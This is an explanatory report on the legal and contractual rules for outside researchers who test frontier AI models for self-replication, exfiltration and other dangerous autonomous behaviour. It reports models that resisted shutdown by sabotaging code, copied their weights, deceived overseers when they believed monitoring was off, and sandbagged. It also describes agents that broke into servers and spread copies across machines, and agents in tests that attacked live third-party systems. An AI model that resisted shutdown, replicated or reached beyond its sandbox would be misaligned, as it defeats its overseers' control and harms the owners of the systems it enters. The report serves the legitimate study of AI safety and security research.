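# Rules for outside researchers who test frontier AI models for dangerous autonomous behaviour

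## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what are they looking for?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Outside researchers, who do not work for the companies that build these models, test them for many things, including whether they would help someone make a biological weapon. Some look for dangerous autonomous behaviour, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative, such as copying itself or attacking computers that nobody told it to attack. The rules for this kind of testing are unsettled. The computer security field has long let strangers attack systems for the owners' benefit, and AI companies have begun to borrow from this practice.

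Dangerous autonomous behaviour matters mostly in agents. A model on its own produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, and allowed to act over many steps towards a goal. The software that connects the model to its tools is called a scaffold, or harness. An agent with a command line can do much of what a person at a keyboard can do, including things nobody asked it to do.

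### The behaviours

Self-exfiltration means a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that in one simulation, an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself onto another drive when its testers told it they were shutting it down.

Self-replication goes further than exfiltration. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines, including its weights, application code and runtime environment, without human supervision. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had a model in Canada break into a server in the United States and install a copy of itself, which then broke into a server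 in Finland. Exfiltration can happen without replication, for example when a weights file sits unused on a stranger's server. An open-weight model can still replicate, although there is nothing to exfiltrate because anyone can download its weights.

Shutdown resistance is any action by a model that stops people from switching it off or delays them. In tests, some models have sabotaged the code meant to shut them down, as Futurism reports.

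A model is scheming when it secretly pursues an aim that its developers or users do not share. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites research in which models deceived their human overseers when the models believed monitoring was off. Testers worry particularly about sandbagging, where a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. If a model can do that, a low score on any other test is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

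### Can it, and will it?

Capability is whether a model can do something if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries without anyone asking. A model may have one without the other, and the tests for them are quite different.

Testers measure capability by telling an agent to carry out the dangerous behaviour. Air and colleagues prompted their agents to break into a server, take its login credentials and install a copy of a model there. Success shows that an agent can do this when instructed, but not whether it would do so without being told to. Testers measure propensity by giving an agent a harmless task and watching whether it takes an opportunity to behave dangerously. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers asked agents to keep the load balanced across a running service while an automated process kept scaling down what the agents had deployed, and looked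 for self-replication under that threat. An earlier study, which Air and colleagues summarise, found that over half of the models in its sample tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines.

Whether that counts as "unprompted" is arguable, because nobody ordered the copying but somebody had built a situation in which it made sense. There was less evidence of such behaviour without that pressure, at least until 2026. British government testers had found no model that spontaneously tried to self-replicate or sandbag, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. They also ran an automated monitor, which can catch only what a model writes down, over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though a few noticed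 they were being tested and acted differently.

Both measurements depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and conditions a tester sets up to find out what a model can or will do. When testers measure capability, the usual risk is underestimating it. The UK AI Security Institute found that, on a public benchmark of software engineering tasks in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over minimal scaffolds on the same generation of models. The measured success rate also depends on how testers count refusals. When Air and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on their replication task, it refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. They excluded the refusals, which gives a success rate of 33%; counting refusals as failures gives 15%. The 33% figure is the better estimate of what the model could do for someone who got past its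 refusals, while 15% is how often these particular prompts succeeded through an ordinary account.

Propensity tests can overstate or understate a model's tendency to behave dangerously. A scenario that pushes the model too hard towards the behaviour may cause it, while an obviously artificial scenario may suppress it, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A propensity result therefore means little without a description of the scenario, including the exact wording of the instructions.

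### A self-replication test, step by step

RepliBench, a capability test that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, breaks self-replication into four skills: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power (and the money for it), getting a copy to run on the new machines, and keeping it running there. In one task the agent must pass the identity checks that financial services require of new customers, and in another it must buy computing time from a cloud provider. TakeoverBench, an outside tracker of AI benchmarks, lists 86 tasks in 20 families.

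One common score for such tasks is pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%, or one attempt in fifteen. That is a generous standard, and for this purpose a reasonable one, since an agent loose on the internet may be able to try again. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, by Air and colleagues' account. The Institute has also followed 11 of the 20 over time. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on them, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

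These numbers describe separate parts of a process. The models did best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and stay installed. The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions, and no run had to carry one stage through to the next. If a model managed each of the four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete the whole sequence in about 13% of attempts, even with no one trying to stop it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a real loss of control would require a model to combine several capabilities over long periods in real environments, which systems could not yet do in February 2026.

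Three months later Air and colleagues closed part of this gap. They work at Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and they tested the whole sequence in one run. The agent had to find a weakness in a web application, steal credentials, take control of the machine, transfer the weights and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The same task, given to successive releases from two companies, produced these results:

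| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Even the weaker models in the table were good at breaking in. They fell short at copying and installing, where the Institute had seen models struggle in 2025, and the improvement came in those steps.

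The targets were easy, each with one planted flaw and no defences. The models in the table also did not copy themselves. Outsiders can use Claude and GPT over the internet but don't have their weights, so the researchers had these models install a copy of Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. In other runs, Qwen models copied their own weights, which is self-replication in the strict sense. The best of these models, with 27 billion parameters and running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. From a single prompt, it also copied itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland, and then to a fourth machine in India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

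The same distinction came up again in October, when *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported work done at Anthropic. It found that GLM-5.2, another open-weight Chinese model, could manage replication from end to end in simplified tests, and projected that much smaller models would match it by the end of 2026. In four of five runs GLM-5.2 took over all eight machines on an isolated network, and in the fifth it took seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. But it installed a different, smaller model on them. Critics objected that the controlling model ran elsewhere and that this was not self-replication, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records. They are right on the definition above. Their objection doesn't apply to the Qwen runs, though,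 which are enough to show that a small, freely available model can replicate against weak targets.

Company policy has meanwhile moved the other way. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards but dropped it from the relevant thresholds in its 2026 policy, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. The companies still study the subject, as Zhou and Freeman's work shows, but a bad result now has less automatic effect inside the company, so it matters more that outside researchers can test for it.

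### Who the outsiders are

Governments run and fund some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has examined more than 30 frontier systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has measured the hacking skills of models including GLM-5.2. An institute needs a company's cooperation to access an unreleased model, but anyone can download open weights.

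Companies also bring in outside assessors for particular jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these assessors can check a company's own evaluations, test the model by independent methods, or supply expertise or staff that the company lacks. It adds that few organisations can do this well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names several that the company has used, including SecureBio for biology and Irregular for security. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. No payment depends on the result. Assessors may get early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and sometimes the model's chain of thought, which is the working it writes out before it answers.

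Embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff, first appeared in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR what it called employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November, on narrower terms, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The main argument for embedding, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late for risks that arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally.

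METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it discloses that it receives "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI covers the computing costs and Transluce takes no payment.

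A company publishes a list of the kinds of flaws it wants to hear about and pays bounty hunters for each report it accepts. The hunters mostly use the same product as the public.

The last group is academics, independent organisations and hobbyists who have no agreement with the developer. They rely on university funding, grants or their own savings. Palisade's study shows how much they can do with commercial access to Claude and GPT, and with open-weight models on rented machines. But the study lost more than half of its GPT-5.4 runs to refusals, the sort of obstacle that a company can remove for an assessor it has invited. These researchers don't have this disadvantage with open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can change the model as they like.

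Outside researchers therefore find it hard to get both access and freedom. An embedded evaluator sees the most but needs the company's permission and is bound by a confidentiality agreement, while a hobbyist with a public account sees the least but is bound only by the terms of service.

### A test that can do harm

The tester of an AI agent sets its goal and environment, but the agent chooses its own commands, some of which the tester may not have foreseen. In most software testing, the software doesn't act on its own. A security hole in a payroll program does no damage until a person uses it, and when a careless security test crashes a hospital's server, a person chose the command that crashed it.

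Air and colleagues, for example, expected their agents to copy model weights from one machine to the next. In some runs, the agent worked out that the same weights were available from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download, and fetched them from there, though no one had suggested it. The download was harmless, but the agent had gone outside the experiment's machines to a third party's service because that was a convenient way to finish the job.

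In a replication test, a successful result is itself dangerous. Air and colleagues were trying to produce a running copy of an agent with instructions to attack the next machine. They used only their own machines and stopped the chain after three hops, when the last copy was fully operational and could have gone on to further targets. If the agent had reached a stranger's server by the same methods, the measurement would have been just as good, but the test would have harmed the server's owner.

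AI companies' own tests have already led to attacks on real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal security tests had got onto the internet, where about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems, by the count in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Anthropic's models broke into real systems the same summer. The models had been told in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In both cases the models ran without the extra safeguards of the public versions because the testers wanted to measure the underlying ability. Drawing out a model's full ability often requires this, so the most informative tests tend to have the least to restrain the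 agent if containment fails.

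## How does computer security give outsiders permission to attack a system?

Companies regularly pay security firms to break into their live systems, which is legal because the companies agree to it first. Hugging Face had not agreed to anything when OpenAI's agents attacked its systems. A hired tester may type the same commands as a criminal without committing a crime, because the tester has authorisation, which is the owner's permission to do things to a system that the law would otherwise forbid.

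### What the law forbids

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Other provisions cover damage, including damage an intruder causes recklessly. The Act applies to practically any computer connected to the internet. It also lets victims sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year.

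Congress never defined "without authorization", but it did define exceeding authorised access as using that access to get or change information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years courts disagreed about whether this definition covered people who used a valid login for a forbidden purpose.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled on what it means to exceed authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the Act, because people exceed authorised access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.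 Van Buren had access to the database, so his motive made no difference.

Under the prosecutors' interpretation, reading the news on a work computer or breaking a website's terms of service could have been a federal crime. The Court did not decide whether a contract or written policy can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password. The ruling also does little to protect outsiders who have no permission at all. If they get past a login, they are still accessing the computer without authorisation, however good their reasons.

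Under section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with the intention of getting access to a program or data, if that access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The attempt doesn't have to succeed or do any damage. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from someone who is.

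The heavier offences depend on harm. The heaviest, section 3ZA, applies when an unauthorised act causes serious damage, or a significant risk of it, and the person intended the damage or was reckless about it. In July 2026 a London court sentenced two young men under this section to five and a half years each for an attack on the city's transport authority, only the second conviction under the section (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). Because recklessness is enough, an uninvited tester who accidentally knocked out a transport network might also be guilty, despite good intentions.

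### A penetration test, step by step

In a penetration test, hired testers attack a system with the tools and methods of real intruders to find out how far one could get. A standard reference is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2008. The software it lists is long out of date, but the paperwork it describes is still useful.

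The first step is a contract. NIST lets organisations decide whether to involve lawyers in an ordinary security assessment, but recommends always involving them in a penetration test. The lawyers may add a confidentiality agreement, a limit on liability, or an indemnity, which is one side's promise to cover the other's losses. NIST also advises that outside testers carry some of the risk, so a firm that crashes a client's server may have to pay for the damage.

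Next, the client and the testers agree on the rules of engagement, which are the written limits of the test. These cover everything in an ordinary assessment plan (scope, staff, logistics, data handling and what to do if something goes wrong) and also permit specific acts that the client's own policies prohibit, such as attacking a system to take control of it. The rules should describe the testers' methods in detail. If the testers plan to crack passwords, for instance, the rules should specify whether the passwords will be captured from network traffic or copied from a password file. Any ban should be worded so that it "leaves no room for interpretation".

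The target list identifies the systems the testers may attack, usually by IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. An exclude list identifies systems they must leave alone, such as NIST's example of a payroll database too important to risk. Before they start, the testers should check public registration records to confirm that the target addresses belong to the client, because one wrong digit could lead them to attack someone else's system.

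A client often doesn't control everything it wants tested. If some of its systems sit on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing as well. The same applies when several organisations share a physical machine, each with its own virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one). Both arrangements are far more common now than in 2008, because so many businesses rent computers from cloud providers. The largest providers have therefore published standing permission for customers to test their own rented systems within set limits.

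NIST wants at least the leader of the test team and the client's senior management to sign, and outside testers should make sure that "proper authority is granted" and keep a signed copy. If the test includes entering buildings, the testers should also carry a signed form, with contact details, to show to guards or police.

The rules also have to prevent confusion during the test. They give the testing hours and a list of people to call, with alternates. They identify the machines the testers will attack from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. Most of the client's staff don't know about a covert test, so the rules must also cover what happens when someone notices it. Otherwise a diligent employee may report a break-in to outside authorities.

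During the test, testers may depart from the rules only with specific permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed the rules. They log each command with the time, the tool and the address of the machine that sent it. The log lets the client tell the testers' actions from an intruder's, and protects the testers if people blame them when something breaks.

NIST calls stop conditions critical. The rules should set out the criteria for halting the test, what the testers will do if they damage the network or discover a real attacker in it, and who can let the test resume. Often only the work on the affected systems has to stop. A test can also be designed to end just before the first action that would cause damage. If the testers find something critical, such as a way to get administrator rights on an essential system, they tell the client's contact at once instead of saving it for the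 final report.

At the end of the test, the testers remove the tools and files they installed, and the client closes any accounts it opened for them. Both sides also have to protect the test data, which would show an attacker how to break in. Simply deleting it is not enough, because someone could recover it. If the client forbids outside testers to keep any access to the data after the final report, NIST wants a qualified person from the client to check that it is gone.

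Even with these precautions, NIST describes penetration testing as a high risk to the client's systems. It suggests that a client consider testing on a copy, with invented personal data, when an attack might crash a service or expose real people's records. Copies usually differ from the live system, however, so testers can miss flaws that exist only in the original. Testers of AI agents face a similar choice when they decide how realistic to make a simulated environment. They also face a difficulty that did not arise when the guide was written, because the rules of engagement are meant to describe in advance what the attacker will do, and an agent chooses its own commands.

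### The Iowa courthouse

In September 2019, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, testers from the Colorado security firm Coalfire, got into the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, in the middle of the night. They set off an alarm and waited for the police. When sheriff's deputies arrived, the men showed them a letter of authorisation. The deputies phoned the officials named in it, who confirmed the job, but the sheriff then came and arrested both men.

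The client was the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) describes how the branch hired the men to test its computers and buildings, and authorised physical testing at five locations. But the courthouse belonged to the county, and the sheriff maintained that the state had no authority to let anybody break into a county building.

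The county charged both men with burglary, a felony, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. KHAK's *Charges Dropped in Iowa Courthouse Break-ins* attributed the incident to "a simple miscommunication" and reported that the men still considered their reputations damaged. Security Boulevard's *Exculpated* (2020) asked who would expunge their arrest records. The men sued, and in January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, Dallas County agreed to pay them $600,000.

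De Mercurio and Wynn believe the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. It suggests that the county did not want to defend the arrest before a jury. But neither the settlement nor the dropped charges resolved whether the state could authorise a break-in at a building it didn't own.

"Miscommunication" describes only part of what went wrong. After the arrest, the state's court administrators said they had never intended or expected the testers to force their way into a building. A more precise description of the permitted methods might have prevented that misunderstanding, but it would not have resolved the sheriff's objection. The testers had most of what NIST asks for, including a contract, a list of sites, a letter for the police and contacts who answered the phone at night, but they did not have the consent of the building's owner.

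So before relying on a signature, a tester has to check that the signer has the power to permit the act. Section 17 of the British Act provides a good test, which is whether the person is entitled to control access of that kind. A letter from the wrong person is still good evidence that the tester didn't mean to commit a crime, since the British Act requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, but this helps mostly after an arrest. In tests of AI agents, a developer can therefore authorise an outsider to test its model, and can open its own machines to that model, but it can't authorise the model to enter anyone else's machines.

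### Permission for strangers

In a penetration test, the company knows the testers and negotiates a written agreement with them. Bug bounty hunters negotiate no such agreement, and the company has usually never heard of them until their first report arrives, after they have already done the testing that needed permission.

A legal safe harbor deals with this by giving everyone permission in advance. It is a public promise not to sue or report researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, publishes a standard version called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor and turns it on by default for every new programme. It offers a separate safe harbor for research on AI systems. With standard wording, researchers don't have to interpret a different legal text for each company.

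Permission then depends on "good faith". HackerOne defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The researcher must also use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. Researchers can meet this definition regardless of their employer or qualifications, and even if they hope for a reward, but extortion rules it out.

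HackerOne holds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, because people will disagree about borderline cases and a company that has just had an embarrassing flaw exposed is a poor judge of them. The two sides should try to agree, and fall back on common practice in the field if they can't. The company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. The safe harbor doesn't change the programme's scope, so researchers still have to check which systems are open to testing.

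Companies may write their own terms instead. The safe harbor policy of IBM (2025) starts from nearly the same definition, but adds IBM itself to those whom the researcher must avoid harming. Its detailed conditions give a stranger much less room than NIST's guide allows a hired tester:

| Action | Hired tester | Stranger under IBM's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from the first machine to others | Yes, within the target list | No |
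| Installing tools | Yes, if the rules permit it, with removal afterwards | No lasting command-line access |
| Phishing staff or entering buildings | Yes, if the rules include it | No |
| Copying data out | Only as the rules on data permit | No |
| When to stop | At the agreed stop conditions | On confirming a flaw or meeting sensitive data |

A hired tester can show how far an intruder would get, but other outsiders can show only that there is a way in. This limit makes sense for ordinary software, where the way in is what needs fixing. It would be less useful for studying self-replication, which consists largely of moving on to other machines.

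In its policy, IBM promises not to pursue legal action against researchers who comply, and declares their work authorised. The authorisation protects researchers more than the promise does. A promise not to sue would leave prosecutors free to act, but when the crime is unauthorised access, the owner's consent is central to the case, whoever brings it. IBM also waives any of its terms and conditions that conflict with the policy. It still reserves some judgements for itself, such as how long researchers must give it to fix a flaw before they publish, which the policy sets as a reasonable time "as defined by IBM".

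The promise binds only the company that makes it. As with the courthouse, a company can authorise outsiders to test its own systems but not those of its suppliers or customers, and a modern website may depend on dozens of other firms. If one of them sues a researcher, IBM promises only to make it known that IBM authorised the work. Woolslayer (2025), writing for HackerOne, where he is a policy lawyer, concedes in *A Safer Future for Security Research* that without supportive national laws, researchers remain exposed to anyone whom a programme's policy doesn't bind.

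### What prosecutors can promise

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the evidence shows that the person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The policy protects researchers even when the system's owner has given no permission, which no company's safe harbor can do. HackerOne now uses the department's definition of such research, which the department borrowed from an exemption in copyright law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes the policy as a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy.

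But the policy is only guidance for prosecutors and did not change the Act. If a prosecutor reads the facts differently and brings charges, the defendant can't use the policy to have them dismissed. The department can also rewrite it without asking Congress. The policy doesn't stop a system's owner from suing, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. It would not have helped De Mercurio and Wynn, who were charged with burglary and trespass under Iowa law.

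John Child, a law professor, told British MPs in February 2026 that few researchers face prosecution, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. He argued that the harm comes from the activity being a crime at all, because people then avoid the work or do it unsure of their legal position. On his view, a policy of restraint does not solve the problem, though it would be reasonable if too many researchers were ending up in court. One British researcher who had entered a criminal's network told a senior police officer, who said not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can run a business, buy professional insurance or instruct colleagues on the basis of that assurance, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

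### New laws in Portugal and Britain

Portugal has gone furthest towards answering this objection. Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025, amends the country's cybercrime law so that some security research is no longer punishable, even if the system's owner has not given permission. It came into force on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026).

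According to Woolslayer's summary, researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods, and immediately report what they find to the system's owner, whoever holds the data, and the national cybersecurity authority. They must not disrupt systems or copy data unnecessarily, and must delete any data they obtained within ten days of the fix. The law excludes some techniques, including phishing, stealing credentials and installing malware.

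The English-language accounts differ on the rule about money. According to Woolslayer, researchers must not seek "improper financial gain", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* describes a ban on acting for economic advantage. The difference matters to bug bounty hunters because they generally seek payment.

The British government has promised a statutory defence, under which a defendant who met its terms would be not guilty even if the prosecution proved unauthorised access. That is firmer protection than an American prosecutor's restraint, but defendants normally raise a defence after being charged, so a researcher might still be arrested. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced the idea in December 2025. In May 2026 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included reform of the Computer Misuse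 Act in a National Security Bill. An industry group called this "a genuine turning point" in the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

The details, reported about a week later, were much less generous. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real, although owners routinely want proof before they act. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 of the nearly 70,000 people working in the sector held that accreditation.

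The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry replies, according to The Record, that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all have less restrictive laws, and that none of them has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is a decent argument, though Germany is an awkward example because its informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, was still calling for changes to the country's computer crime law in *Zeit zu handeln* in August 2026.

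People also disagree about whether the defence should depend on who the researcher is or on what the researcher did. Accreditation is easy for a court to check, and it gives the government some control over who tests British systems. But academics, hobbyists and bounty hunters find a large share of reported flaws, and most of them would not be accredited. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, objected that such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Computer Weekly reported that CyberUp instead proposes a defence that professionals could raise in court if they had followed a set framework. That seems the better approach, since a narrow test of status would still leave most uninvited researchers without a defence. It is also closer to both Portugal's law and the American definition of good faith.

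The same British reforms would introduce Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a suspected hacker may do before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Breaching one could lead to prison. Paul Foster, who heads the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, said they were due in late 2027 or early 2028, Poireault reported. The police want them for people like one of the two transport hackers, who broke his bail conditions twice. Unless the orders exempt good-faith research, a researcher who fell outside the narrow defence could in principle face one too.

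In July 2026, members of the House of Lords were still pressing for reform during a debate on a different bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*. The Home Office had said in May that it was still refining the proposal. Under the plans that The Record described, accredited researchers would have to carry out their tests personally and could not direct others to do so. One point the Home Office had not addressed was whether a test run by an AI agent would count as the researcher's own.

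## What may an uninvited researcher do to a frontier model?

Suppose a researcher has a paid account with an AI company and no other connection to it. She wants to know whether the company's model can replicate. She rents two servers, leaves a security hole in one, and tells an agent running the model to break in, install a copy of an open-weight model and start it, as Air and colleagues did. The agent attacks only machines she controls, so she faces little legal risk under hacking laws.

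The company's terms of service are a bigger problem for an uninvited researcher. Every user accepts this contract when opening an account, and it includes a usage policy, a list of what users may not do. Companies write these lists mainly to stop criminals, but the wording often covers her tests too.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. On a natural reading, an uninvited researcher breaks the first rule as soon as she starts testing, whatever prompts she uses. She could argue that a replication test counts as "model evaluation and benchmarking", which OpenAI permits in a passage about training other models, but a specific ban normally outweighs a general permission. She could also ask for an exception, which OpenAI grants case by case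 to "specific partners", sometimes with written terms, but if she got one she would no longer be uninvited.

Anthropic's rules restrict her less. Its *Usage Policy* bans malware, unauthorised break-ins and automated tools for compromising many systems at once, and a self-replicating agent could easily fall under all three bans. But the policy exempts lawful security research on systems that the user owns or operates, and her two servers seem to qualify.

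That exemption applies to the rules on computer systems. A separate rule forbids users from bypassing a model's guardrails "by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs (e.g., jailbreaking or prompt injection)" unless Anthropic has authorised it. Jailbreaking means finding a prompt that makes a model do something it would otherwise refuse, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads. So if Claude refuses to attack her server, she can't reword the request until it complies. She can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the safeguards for approved users who do security work.

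Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans generating content that facilitates malware or the circumvention of "abuse protections or safety filters". Google says it "may make exceptions" for scientific reasons, among others, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. This is the broadest research exemption of the four, but the researcher can't safely rely on it because Google decides whether it applies and she has no way under the policy to find out beforehand.

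SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". "Adversarial prompting" could cover almost any prompt designed to make a model misbehave. Only members of "an official Red Team" (people who attack the system on the company's behalf) and people with the company's written consent may circumvent safeguards.

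This is how the four policies seem to apply to three versions of her experiment:

| Experiment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts tell the agent to replicate between her own machines | Banned | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably banned |
| The same, with a jailbreak | Banned | Needs authorisation | Banned, unless Google makes an exception | Needs written consent |
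| The agent gets a harmless task, and she watches whether it replicates | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

The last row is odd because OpenAI's ban covers propensity tests even though the researcher asks for nothing harmful and bypasses no safeguards. The ban depends on the purpose of the work, so a programmer could send the same prompts to the same model to get a job done without breaking any rule.

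Even when a test is allowed, the researcher is responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic makes users responsible for the actions of agents they build or deploy, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do the same for its agentic features.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit important research into how easily users can breach a model's guardrails. They also had trouble working out which of Google's several documents applied to which product. OpenAI required its review and approval for national security uses, but they found no link for requesting it. That requirement is still in force and could affect a researcher whose grant comes from a defence ministry.

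The terms can also change during a study. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, require at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user. Other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them.

### What the company can do

If a company catches the researcher breaking its rules, it can act without suing her. Anthropic, for example, may warn her, slow, limit or suspend her access, or close her account. Its software may also block an output, but Anthropic says a block does not in itself mean she has broken the policy. If Anthropic bans her, using another account to get around the ban is a further violation.

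Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar sequence for developers. Staff may email the user to ask about the work, then limit or suspend access, and close it permanently as a last resort. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to look for violations. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and documents.

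OpenAI can suspend or delete a consumer account if the user breaches its terms or usage policies, or if OpenAI determines that their use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. It therefore doesn't have to establish that a researcher broke a rule. Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models come under a separate contract, the *Services Agreement*, which also forbids bypassing safety mitigations.

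A researcher could also face a lawsuit. Under the consumer terms, most disputes go to a private arbitrator if informal settlement fails, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account. But OpenAI can go straight to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". The terms also require a business or organisation to cover OpenAI's costs if its use of the service leads a third party to sue OpenAI. A small nonprofit whose agent damaged a stranger's server could therefore owe money to both the server's owner and OpenAI.

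Account suspension is the penalty researchers have actually faced. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It leaves out most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. One case it describes is that of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and opening new accounts is difficult because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

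In their nearest example of legal action, OpenAI tried to have The New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Because the newspaper was suing OpenAI, the case is weak evidence of how the company would treat a safety researcher, but it does show that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as an attack.

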